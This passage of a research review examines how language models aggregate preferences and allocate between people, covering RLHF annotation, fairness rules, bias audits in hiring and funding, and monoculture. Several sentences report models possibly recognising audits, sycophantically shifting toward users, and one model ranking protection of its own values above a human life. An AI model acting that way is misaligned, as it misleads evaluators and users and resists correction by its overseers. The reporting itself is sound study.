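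The mathematics above treats the group of annotators as fixed. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) summarises what Anthropic disclosed about the people who labelled its data in 2022. They all lived in the United States, and 68 per cent were white. About 80 per cent were 45 or younger, and more than 70 per cent had a degree. The company disclosed less about later models. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, it said it worked with several data-work platforms and listed the kinds of task involved.

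Whether an unrepresentative pool of annotators is a problem depends on how their judgments are used. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three uses of annotation, as an extension of the developer's own judgment, as evidence, and as authority. A developer who wants annotators to apply its written rules needs careful people more than representative ones. But if the annotators' choices are meant to decide what the public should get, it matters a great deal that nobody outside one country took part. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly argues that a reward model trained on contractors' pooled labels combines their preferences by an implicit rule and does not represent "society's preferences".

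Changing the annotators can change many individual labels without changing the summary figures that developers watch. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons of answers from six models. The two groups disagreed substantially about which answer was better but ranked the models identically. Six models are too few to reveal the problem. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking with a probability of 0.86. Most datasets can't be checked this way because they don't record who gave each label.

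Agreement on a word can also hide disagreement about what it means. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was requested by 49 per cent, and no other value by more than a quarter. Of those who requested truthfulness, some wanted claims with sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. Many respondents also distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request, which a choice between two answers can't record. The respondents were all English-speaking crowdworkers, and the percentages are approximate because two people coding the same replies agreed only moderately.

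Two answers to a question can both be right. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent, which can be 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined it to form Malaysia. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged three answers to each of 107 requests, marking each answer separately as acceptable or not, with three people per request. For 79 per cent of requests, at least two answers had majority support, so picking a single winner would have discarded an answer that most judges accepted.

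The finding that 79 per cent of requests had two or more answers with majority support is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, the figure would still have been about 80 per cent. The 79 per cent figure does show that people often accept more than one answer, which a forced choice hides. The evidence that the discarded answers reflected local or cultural perspectives comes from the participants' written reasons.

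Some disagreements between raters don't reflect values worth preserving. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels record a stable preference, some record a weak preference that depends on how the question was asked, and some record no preference at all. A developer who preserved every disagreement would therefore keep some careless labels along with minority views.

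### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes fitting a separate reward model to each group of annotators, then training the language model to maximize the lowest group's average reward, still with a penalty for drift. The same rule split the town's budget five and five. In both cases it ignores group size, so the outcome depends on who counts as a group.

A method that learns only from the worst-off group at each step can also be hard to train. *APPA* (2026) notes that such a method discards what every other group contributes and can stall once the worst-off group improves. *APPA* instead gives every group some weight and shifts weight towards groups that have done badly so far.

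Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare is a milder form of protection. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators from their choices between chatbot answers, then calculated how each would fare under different rules. Three rules left some people worse off than a coin toss between the two answers: maximising total welfare, standard RLHF and following a random annotator. A guaranteed minimum prevented this, but average welfare fell further as the minimum rose. Most of this loss came from protecting a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. The study used a simplified model of preferences with 15 features and did not train a chatbot under any of these rules.

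### Learning directly from pairwise preferences

Nash learning replaces the single score with a game between two versions of the model, each trained to give answers that people would prefer to the other's. Without a drift penalty, the solution is a "maximal lottery", a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average.

When majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery spreads its probability across the options. Suppose one person ranks the colours red, blue, green; another ranks them green, red, blue; and a third ranks them blue, green, red. Then red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one. The lottery picks each colour a third of the time, while the Borda count produces a tie that chance variation in training may break.

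When one answer beats all the others, however, the lottery always chooses it. In the example with five people, it picks blue, and in the 55–45 split, it picks A every time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend the lottery partly because it respects majorities. It also has the best guarantee of average utility in the bounds of Gölz and colleagues. But a minority that is consistently outvoted can fare worse under the lottery than under the method it would replace.

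### Offering more than one answer

If people want different answers, a model could offer more than one. Halpern and colleagues describe systems with several reward models, each fitted to part of the population. Such a system can show a range of answers, write a consensus statement, let users choose, or pick one of the fitted models at random each time. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies how offering several answers can serve a population with divided preferences.

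Giving several answers suits questions where each user can take what they need. A Malaysian student, for example, can read about both 1957 and 1963. It helps much less with an allocation decision, because if a model produces three rankings of the applicants for one job, someone still has to choose between them.

### Fitting answers to the user

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for adapting models to individuals. If 60 per cent of annotators like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful caveats, a personalised model can give each user the style they want. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent over non-personalised models on LaMP, a set of tests for personalisation.

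Brodkey, Tamez and Roth tested a version for groups in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (October 2026). Their method produces one model whose answers depend on the user's groups, which may overlap. It gives every listed group the best possible worst-case guarantee at once, and a better one to groups whose members mostly agree. In an experiment using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This means the best fixed choice for that group would have satisfied its members 8 per cent more than the new method did, and 28 per cent more than Nash learning did.

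The method requires each user's group memberships during training and again whenever the model answers. Someone also has to list the groups in advance, so a minority that nobody thought of gets no guarantee of its own. Accuracy for a group depends on how many of its own members took part, so reaching a given accuracy for a group that makes up 1 per cent of users takes about 100 times as many comparisons in total as reaching it for the whole population.

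Personalisation alone doesn't remove the majority's influence. *PAFO* (2026) points out that a personalised reward model trained on everyone's data still tends to learn the majority's pattern, because the majority supplies most of the examples. Its remedy is to continue training a copy of the model on only the minority's data, which again requires group labels.

A model that adapts to its user may also learn to agree with them. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that a system can reflect a whole population's views on average while telling each person only what they already think. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to move towards the user's view and rarely gave good reasons for doing so. Gârbacea accepts that filter bubbles and manipulation are risks, and proposes limits that no user's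 preferences could override.

In allocation decisions, the larger problem with personalisation is that the user is often not the person affected. When a recruiter asks a model to rank applicants, personalisation fits the ranking to the recruiter's preferences, not the applicants'. If the recruiter's past choices disfavoured people from a minority group, a model that has adapted to those choices will tend to repeat them.

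## What language models do when they choose between people

Researchers show language models invented candidates, changing one detail at a time, to find out which default norms the models apply when they choose between people. The results often conflict. In some tests, models favour women and ethnic minorities, and in others they do the opposite, sometimes even when the models are the same. The results differ partly because researchers posed the choice in different ways.

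### Rating, ranking and dividing money

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave the same requests for help, worded in several ways, to 14 models from seven companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lukk wrote the 600 appeals by hand after studying about 1.3 million GoFundMe fundraising campaigns. They ask for money for medical bills, rent or education. Only the name signals race and gender, as with Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes or Young Kim, and Lukk picked names that survey respondents had rated as similarly competent and hardworking.

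Each model rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked groups of two to five appeals, and divided $10,000 among the people in each group. The instructions gave "funding priority" as the criterion but did not define the phrase.

When models rated appeals one at a time, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When models ranked appeals side by side, they placed Asian claimants an average of 0.067 places below white claimants, equivalent to dropping one place in one ranking out of 15. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places below white claimants, though that could be chance, and Black claimants did as well as white ones. These differences are tiny, but the direction reversed for Asian claimants, so whether an auditor reported an advantage or a penalty for them would have depended on whether the audit used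 ratings or rankings.

When models divided money, the result depended on how obvious the comparison was. In some groups, the appeals were identical except for the names. In others, each claimant told a different story, and Lukk rotated the stories so that no race or gender had better ones overall.

| | Identical appeals | Different stories |
|---|---|---|
| Race comparisons split equally (median model) | 100% | 2% |
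| Gender comparisons split equally (median model) | 100% | 28% |
| Average race gap | $36 | $121 |
| Average gender gap | $25 | $102 |

Four people shared the money in the race comparisons, so $121 is about 5 per cent of an average share. The figure averages the size of each model's gap, whichever group gained, so it doesn't mean that minority claimants lost $121. Chance differences also increase this average, and can increase it more when the stories vary, so some of the rise from $36 to $121 may be noise.

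Grok 4.20 was the main exception to the equal splitting, dividing the money equally in only about a third of the race comparisons. The ranking task required a strict order, but some models gave tied places in 6.8 per cent of race comparisons with identical appeals and 0.06 per cent of those with different stories.

Lukk suggests that the models may recognise an audit, or may have seen similar bias tests in training. More charitably, they may split equally because that is the right answer when only the names differ. But a model that ignored names would also show no consistent gap between groups when the stories differed, once those differences balanced out. Real appeals are never identical, so a test that uses identical ones examines models in the situation where they are least likely to discriminate.

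### Why the cause of need matters more than the name

Each of Lukk's situations came in five versions, which differed in the cause given for the need. In one situation, a person without a working car has lost shifts, is two months behind on rent and faces eviction. In the first version, the car was damaged in an accident. In the second, the owner put off getting the engine checked. In the third, the owner crashed while driving drunk, and the fourth adds that the owner has since started counselling. The fifth gives no cause.

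These differences affected people's shares far more than names did. People whose need had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people who had brought it on themselves through an ordinary choice. The second group received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drunk driving. Within this last group, those who had begun to change received $795 more than those who had not. Five people shared $10,000, so these gaps were 23 to 40 per cent of the average share of $2,000. The median model split the money equally in only 3 per cent of cases, even when the appeals were identical except for the cause.

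This pattern follows a norm that social scientists call deservingness, the common judgment that people in need through bad luck merit more help than people whose own conduct caused their need. Wim van Oorschot and Femke Roosma drew on surveys from many countries to identify five things that Western publics consider when they judge welfare claimants: how much control claimants had over their need, how grateful they seem, what they have contributed, whether they belong to the same group as the person judging them, and how great their need is. Lukk mainly varied the first of these, control.

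Models could pick up the norm from news reports and charity appeals, or from annotators who share it, and Lukk's test can't separate these sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 followed the norm most closely, and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed it least, which suggests that greater ability won't remove it.

There is a case for letting models apply the norm. Donors may want their money to go to people who were unlucky, and someone in treatment may be less likely to need rescuing again. But the eviction is just as bad whatever caused it, and fault is hard to judge from a few sentences. The owner who put off the engine check may not have been able to pay for one. Applying the norm also favors people who know to explain themselves and express regret.

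Lukk also changed the instructions on a subset of the appeals. When models were asked to favour those "who would benefit most from receiving the funds", the median model's gap between appeals with outside causes and those with self-inflicted ones grew from $165 to $280. Asking models to favour the "most deserving" raised it to $381, as one would expect. The rise to $280 is harder to defend, because two people facing the same eviction would benefit about equally from avoiding it.

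The deservingness norm can also disadvantage a minority group when a model's decisions don't depend on names. In Lukk's test, each cause appeared equally often for every group, but real files may differ between groups because people's circumstances differ or because officials describe them differently. Suppose the share of appeals that mention a stigmatised cause and no attempt to change is 15 percentage points higher in one group, while the other group has that many more appeals that mention the same cause with such an attempt. If appeals without the attempt receive $795 less, the first group would receive about $119 less per person on average, nearly the same as the race gap in the disguised comparisons.

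Lukk uses the norm to describe human judgment and expresses strong concern about models that punish stigmatised needs. The study has no human results for the same appeals, so it can't show whether models are harsher than people. It also switched off or limited the models' extended reasoning. Still, an institution that wants to reward blamelessness can write that into its rules, where claimants can see it and object, which they can't do when a model infers that rule from the words "funding priority".

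### Hiring before and after post-training

Job applicants usually differ in ability as well as identity, so Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) varied both in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They had 29 models each make 70,800 choices between pairs of applicants for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American employment. The résumés varied in education, experience and skills, and each stated the applicant's gender, race and disability status. The researchers then estimated how much weight each model gave to each of these factors.

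The 20 post-trained models selected women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8 per cent more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than others. These figures are ratios, so a 13 per cent advantage means that the model picks the woman about 53 times in 100 when she and a man are equally qualified. Another year of education would help her about as much. Every post-trained model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. Models differed more on disability, with some favouring disabled candidates and others penalising them by more than the average.

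Human employers behave differently from the models. Wang and colleagues compared the models with a review of 169 correspondence tests, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name.

| Group | Positive responses from employers | Selection by post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
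| Black candidates, compared with white | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled candidates, compared with others | 41% fewer | 6% less |

The 9 per cent for Black candidates differs from the 8 per cent above because the researchers averaged the models differently. On these figures, a disabled applicant would do far better with a model than with a typical employer. The comparison is rough because employers in these studies decided whether to reply to an application, while the models read an explicit statement of identity and had to choose between two people. It also depends on which employer study is used, since an experiment with Fortune 500 companies found a racial penalty of about 9 per cent, much less than 32 per cent.

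Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after post-training to find out where the pattern came from. After post-training, the advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large, and the disability penalty was 2.5 times as large. The researchers conclude that post-training amplifies all three.

That is correct for a candidate's chances, but post-training also amplified nearly everything else. Before it, qualifications had almost no effect on the models' choices, which were close to random. Post-training made the weights on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to those weights, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by between a tenth and a half, and the disability penalty shrank by at least a quarter. A disabled candidate therefore needs less extra education to cancel the penalty than before post-training, but is more likely to lose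 to an equally qualified rival.

The effects also vary with the job and the résumé. Women's advantage was larger in better-paid occupations, and the penalty for disabled candidates was larger in occupations where more disabled people work. Post-training made models reward the same skills more in all three groups, but the increase was smallest for disabled candidates. It also added a penalty of 5 to 7 per cent for members of these groups whose résumés showed no work experience, which particularly disadvantages people whom earlier discrimination has kept out of work.

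### Where the disability penalty may come from

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample whose data is fully public. Of the 110,295 post-training examples about safety that they examined, 4.6 per cent mentioned disability, 5.1 per cent race and 5.8 per cent gender. The differences were larger among examples that argued for a group's equal standing: 34 per cent fewer of these examples concerned disability than gender, and 40 per cent fewer concerned disability than race.

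A model trained on such data would get less practice at treating disabled people as equals. Wang and colleagues also point out that fairness on race or gender usually means ignoring the characteristic, while a disabled employee may need an employer to notice the disability and adapt the job. A model that has learned only to disregard group membership has not learned to account for such needs.

Nobody has yet confirmed this by adding examples about disability and retraining the model. The counts come from one family of models, and the training data for most others is secret.

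The researchers also changed one label on a résumé, for example from non-disabled to disabled, and measured how far this pushed the model's internal state towards choosing that candidate at each stage of its calculation. In the larger Olmo 3 model, the three groups started out about the same, but by the final stage post-training had moved the label's effect by +0.44 for Black candidates, +0.27 for women and −0.08 for disabled candidates. This indicates where in the calculation the groups separate. It is weaker evidence about why they separate, because a measurement taken just before the answer is close to measuring the answer itself.

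### Choices that people want to win or avoid

Rozado (2026) tested 20 language models for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*. The models compared two people's files and chose one person in 12 situations where being chosen helps, such as a promotion, a mortgage or asylum, and 12 where it hurts, such as eviction, arrest or deportation. Each pair of files appeared twice, with the identities swapped the second time, so neither group had better files overall.

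The models favoured women mainly when giving out benefits, and there was little sign that they also spared women harms. They chose women in 56.4 per cent of the favourable decisions, and in 54.1 per cent when Rozado removed the line stating gender but left the names. They showed no clear preference in the two medical situations, emergency treatment and organ transplants. In the unfavourable situations, they picked men 51.3 per cent of the time, and the only clear difference was that they blamed men more often for a couple's conflict.

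Ethnicity mattered less. The models picked white candidates slightly less often in the favourable choices, but this difference disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity line. There was no such difference in the unfavourable choices.

The order of the files mattered about as much as gender. Across the favourable gender tests, the person listed first was chosen 57.2 per cent of the time. Researchers cancel out this effect by varying the order, but a recruiter who pastes in a list once does not. If the list runs in order of arrival, late applicants are at a disadvantage. Among British medical applicants in 1990, those from ethnic minorities applied later on average, so a preference unrelated to identity could still disadvantage one group more than another.

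### Dialect as a signal of race

People also reveal their background through the way they write. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King showed models text in African American English or standard American English without mentioning race. Some models described African Americans positively when asked about them directly, but attached very negative traits to speakers of the dialect. They also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death. As Lukk notes, training on human feedback seemed to widen the gap between how the models described African Americans when asked and how they judged speakers of the dialect.

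One possible reason is that post-training teaches a model how to respond when race comes up, but much less often what to do when a person's grammar is the only clue to it. The models in that study are now several generations old, so its results can't be taken to describe current systems.

Later research supports the broader point that the signal matters. In 2025, Bai and colleagues found that models that passed explicit bias tests still formed biased associations. They argue that asking models to compare people reveals hidden bias better than asking about one person at a time. In 2026, Tonneau and colleagues, including Hofmann, found that different signals of the same identity led to inconsistent conclusions about a model's bias.

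Neither Lukk, Wang and colleagues nor Rozado varied dialect, so their findings that models sometimes favour Black candidates don't show how those models would treat a candidate who writes in African American English. Applicants can leave their race off a form more easily than they can keep the writing in a cover letter from suggesting it.

### What models accept as a fair share

Allocation includes choosing between people and judging whether a division is fair. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models problems that 150 people had answered in an earlier study.

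In one of them, four pirates divide ten items of treasure. The person answering is one of the pirates and values the items at $236 in total. That person receives a trophy and a jacket, which they value at $73. This is more than a quarter of the total ($59), so the division is proportional from their point of view. It is also envy-free if they would not prefer anyone else's bundle. If another pirate holds the diamond, the radio and the stone bust, the division is not envy-free, because the person answering values those items at $101.

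Items like these can't be split, so often no division is envy-free. There are weaker standards, such as one that allows envy that would end if the other person gave up one item. About half the time, people accepted shares that met only a weaker standard. Most models accepted them much less often, and the most advanced reasoning models almost never did.

Models and people also differed when they could swap bundles. If a swap would leave both sides at least as well off, models made it more than 80 per cent of the time and people less than half the time. But a substantial share of people made swaps that left them worse off and helped someone else, which most models never did.

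Newer models were not closer to human judgment. GPT-5.6 Terra matched people's individual answers 61 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for Phi-4, a much smaller model. Training two models on the human answers produced uneven gains, and Phi-4 improved mainly by learning to give the most common response. Minority views are lost this way, as they can be when developers fit a reward model to a majority.

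Han and colleagues warn that a strict model could reject a deal that the people it represents would have taken. The wording of the question also changed the standard that models applied. The models whose reasoning the researchers could read usually checked whether a share was proportional or envy-free when asked if it was acceptable, but mostly considered their own gain when asked if they wanted to swap. The study is a limited guide to allocation decisions because each model judged its own share and none of the problems involved need or merit. But it suggests that a model acting for one person may follow quite different rules from a model asked to be fair to everyone.

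### Implied values of lives

The most widely discussed results concern lives. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, for example one in which some number of people from one country are saved and one in which some number from another country are. The model had to answer A or B. From thousands of such answers the researchers estimated a utility for each outcome, then fitted a curve for each country:

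U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of people, a measures how much extra numbers matter, and b sets the country's starting level. An exchange rate is the number of people from one country whose utility equals that of one person from another. For GPT-4o, the researchers reported that roughly ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. They note that the same model may answer that it has no such preference when asked directly.

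The logarithm makes these ratios very sensitive to a and b. Suppose a is 1 for both countries and Japan's b is 2.3 higher. One Japanese life then has the same utility as e^2.3, or about ten, American lives. If the difference in b were half as large, the ratio would be about three to one. If a were half as large instead, so that utility depended less on how many people were saved, the ratio would be about 100 to one. A large ratio can therefore reflect a low sensitivity to the number of people saved as well as a preference between countries.

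The blogger Arctotherium (2025) interpreted the same results as showing that Nigerian lives were valued at about 20 times American ones, and repeated the experiment on newer models. Most of them valued white people and men less than other groups, and only Grok treated groups equally. Pirate Wires published this under the headline "White Lives Don't Matter", which goes well beyond what forced choices between A and B can establish.

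One problem is that the models were not given the option of calling two lives equal. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had GPT-4o compare the same countries on two scales. The model again preferred some countries to others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but on a five-point scale it chose "No preference" every time for every pair.

The original finding still matters, because a neutral option gives a model an easy and respectable way to avoid choosing, much like splitting $10,000 equally among identical appeals. If a system had to choose between two people it rated the same, whatever broke the tie would decide who was saved. But consistently breaking ties in one direction is very different from being willing to let ten people die to save one.

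The question is also ambiguous. The model is asked which state of the world it prefers but isn't told that choosing one group means the other dies, so it could treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the better or more surprising one.

Context also affects how models choose. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, either directly or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order barely changed, and saving a life always ranked above receiving money. But in the typical comparison, the amount of money a model treated as equal to a life nearly doubled between contexts. When writing school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, compared with none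 when it was asked directly.

For the median pair of outcomes, the exchange rate in one context was 2.47 times the rate in another. Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates by dividing one utility by the other, without using the logarithmic curve, so their figure can't directly correct the ten-to-one estimate. But it is evidence against treating any such number as a fixed property of a model.

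Nationality does affect models' choices in other tests. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) cites earlier work on trolley-style dilemmas, in which someone must decide who is put in harm's way. In that work, nationality influenced Llama, Mistral and Qwen models more than gender or age did. Many models therefore probably lean towards some nationalities when they can't remain neutral. The size of that tendency is unknown, and nobody has shown that a model handling a real emergency would make choices at the published rates.

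### Which disagreements remain

Differences in study design explain some of the contradictions. In 2024 Nghiem and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 preferred women when picking from a group of job candidates, but proposed lower salaries for women when considering candidates one by one. Both results can be right because they measure different decisions. How researchers signal identity also seems to matter. The small ethnic difference Rozado found disappeared without an explicit label. This may be one reason why Wang and colleagues, who always stated race, found a clear advantage for Black candidates, while Lukk, who used only names, found none in rankings.

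How fair a model appears can depend heavily on the test. Grok was the only egalitarian model in Arctotherium's comparisons of lives, but in Lukk's test it split money equally between races less often than any other model. The two tests used different versions of Grok, but neither result alone is enough to identify the fairest model.

The difference between rating people and ranking them can't explain all the conflicting findings. Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, describes research by Gaebler and colleagues in which 11 models rated job applicants from their résumés and interview transcripts. Women and minorities scored slightly higher than white men, often by a few percentage points, and changing the prompt didn't alter this. Salinas and colleagues, who tested some of the same models, found lower ratings for women and minorities. Lukk attributes such conflicts to audit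 design and likens the lower ratings to the penalties in the ranking task. But by Lukk's own summary, both teams had models rate people one at a time, as did two other studies that found penalties.

The explanation may lie in the names, the jobs, the wording or the model versions, but Lukk didn't vary any of these enough to tell. The models' age alone doesn't seem to explain the results. Several of the negative findings come from GPT-3.5, but a test of Claude 2.0, a model from the same period, found a preference for disadvantaged groups.

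Researchers also disagree about which stage of training produces these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect they come from the text that models first learn from, because models from different companies grow more alike as they get larger. Trhlik and colleagues also think the effects of context come from this early stage. Wang and colleagues found that demographic preferences were small until post-training. Their evidence is stronger for hiring because they compared the same models before and after post-training. They didn't study choices about lives or nationality, and the answer could be different there.

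The disability penalty has caused less argument, mainly because few people have looked for it. Lukk and Rozado both left disability out.

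## How unequal allocations reinforce themselves and spread

The tests of language models described so far measure one decision at a time, but real decisions are connected. This year's decisions become next year's training data, and someone who is rejected by one employer may be screened by the same software at the next. A small bias can therefore last longer and spread further than a single test would indicate.

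### Records that leave people out

A lender that refuses someone never learns whether they would have repaid. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) notes the same problem in hiring, where employers see the work only of people they hired, and in predictions of reoffending, where the outcome is known only for prisoners who were released.

This makes underestimates of a group much harder to correct than overestimates. Suppose a lender serves any group whose past borrowers repaid at least 90 per cent of the time, and the true rate is 92 per cent in every group. The lender has records of 2,000 loans to a large group and 20 to a small one. The large group's recorded rate will fall below 90 per cent by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The small group's will fall below it if there are three or more defaults, which happens about 21 per cent of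 the time. The lender then stops lending to the small group, gets no new records about it, and keeps its wrong estimate indefinitely. If all 20 had repaid, the lender would have carried on, and later loans would have brought the estimate down towards 92 per cent.

Real lenders score individuals on many details, but the same thing can happen with any detail that few past borrowers shared.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

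Predictive policing software uses crime records to direct patrols. Some of those records come from residents' reports, and others from what officers see on patrol. Officers on patrol can only discover crime where the software sent them.

Ensign and colleagues model this with an urn of coloured balls. A town has one officer and two districts, A and B. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every morning someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added to the urn.

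Suppose the two districts are identical, the officer finds a crime every day, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first three draws are all red, the odds change like this:

| Morning | Red balls | Black balls | Chance of patrolling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% |

The officer has a 50 per cent chance of spending the first three days in a single district (2/3 × 3/4), compared with 25 per cent if they tossed a coin each morning. In the long run, A's share of patrols is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. In one in five such towns, one of two identical districts therefore ends up with more than 90 per cent of the patrols.

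A real police force starts with far more records, so chance matters less and past patrols matter more. If the urn begins with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because officers used to patrol A more, A's share will stay close to 60 per cent. On average the imbalance neither grows nor shrinks, because officers keep finding crime in proportion to how often they look.

The result is more extreme when crime rates differ. Suppose a patrol finds crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, which would give B about 52 per cent of them. They prove that B eventually gets all of them, but only in the very long run. From an even start with 100 records per district, B's share would reach 90 per cent only after trillions of recorded crimes.

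The runaway feedback was much faster in a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California, which had a wider gap between districts and dropped old records over time. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on one district, which should have had 57 per cent of them.

The correction is to discard records from a district in proportion to how often the officer goes there. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and the crime rates are still 10 and 11 per cent. That produces 90 records from A and 11 from B, so A appears to have about eight times as much crime. Dropping 90 per cent of A's records and 10 per cent of B's leaves 9 and 9.9, which matches the true ratio. With this change, the Oakland simulation settled near the right shares. Filtering the records that went into PredPol, a commercial policing program, produced a similar improvement in simulations.

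Residents' reports also limit the damage. If they carry the same weight as officers' discoveries, the researchers' formula gives the Oakland district about 60 per cent of patrols instead of 57, a small error but not a runaway. This assumes that residents report crime equally reliably in every district and that officers record the same share of it. If officers are stricter in one district, discarding records by patrol frequency won't remove that bias. The argument rests on models and simulations, so it shows how a runaway could happen but not how often one has.

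The correction works only if every district gets some visits. A lender with a firm cut-off has no repayment records for people below it, so it has nothing to reweight. It would have to lend to a few of them to find out whether they repay, which is one argument for randomised selection.

### When every employer uses the same model

Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If they decide independently, about 0.1 per cent of applicants are rejected by all ten (½ multiplied by itself ten times). If they all use the same model, 50 per cent are. Applicants average five acceptances in both cases, but with the shared model half of them get ten and the other half get none.

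Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming of a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure it in *Picking on the Same Person* by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the decisions were independent. The ratio in the example is about 500. In their experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably had higher ratios. Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

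*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups and Bommasani, 2023) examined commercial and other deployed systems across eleven datasets of text, images and speech. Some people got a wrong result from every available system, and improvements to individual systems rarely reduced the number of such people.

The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers with online games. The games measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database, so applicants did well if they played like people already in the job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022. The models recommended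 against about 42 per cent of them, and the paper treats these as rejections because recruiters seldom considered those applicants further.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent failed at all four. If rejections had been independent, with a 42 per cent chance at each position, about 3 per cent would have. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten, 4 per cent failed at all ten. That is only about 20 people, but independent rejections at that rate would have produced almost none. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so a single bad session could count against them many times.

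Rejections also clustered by race. For about one position in ten, Black applicants were selected at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. Those positions received a quarter of the applications that Black people submitted.

When pymetrics scored 939 sampled applicants with 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But in a simulation where people applied to positions similar to those they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1 per cent. They would have needed only ten if the decisions had been independent.

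To check whether this happens only with algorithms, Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with a correspondence test by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that test, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. But the contrast is limited evidence, because Kline's team deliberately made its applicants equally appealing, which left employers few differences in ability to agree about. Real applicants differ in ability, and human recruiters deciding independently would also tend to reject the weakest. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of ability, so they can't say how much of the excess came from sharing a vendor.

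### Different language models, similar rejections

Employers who use different language models might be expected to avoid this problem, but the models resemble each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that were filling the same kind of job and interviewed their top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, these shares of applicants would get no interview:

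| How firms choose | Applicants with no interview |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.3% |
| Each with a randomly chosen language model | About 20% |
| All with the same language model | 75% |

Using a variety of models clearly helps, but different models are still far from independent. Some of the 20 per cent may have been poor candidates. But on a large set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them, so variety may not increase as models improve.

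Post-training seems to make models agree more. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models before and after post-training, on pairs of candidates for 76 occupations. A candidate was counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other person. Post-training raised the excluded share from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. Most of the increase came from models agreeing more about qualifications, which an employer would want.

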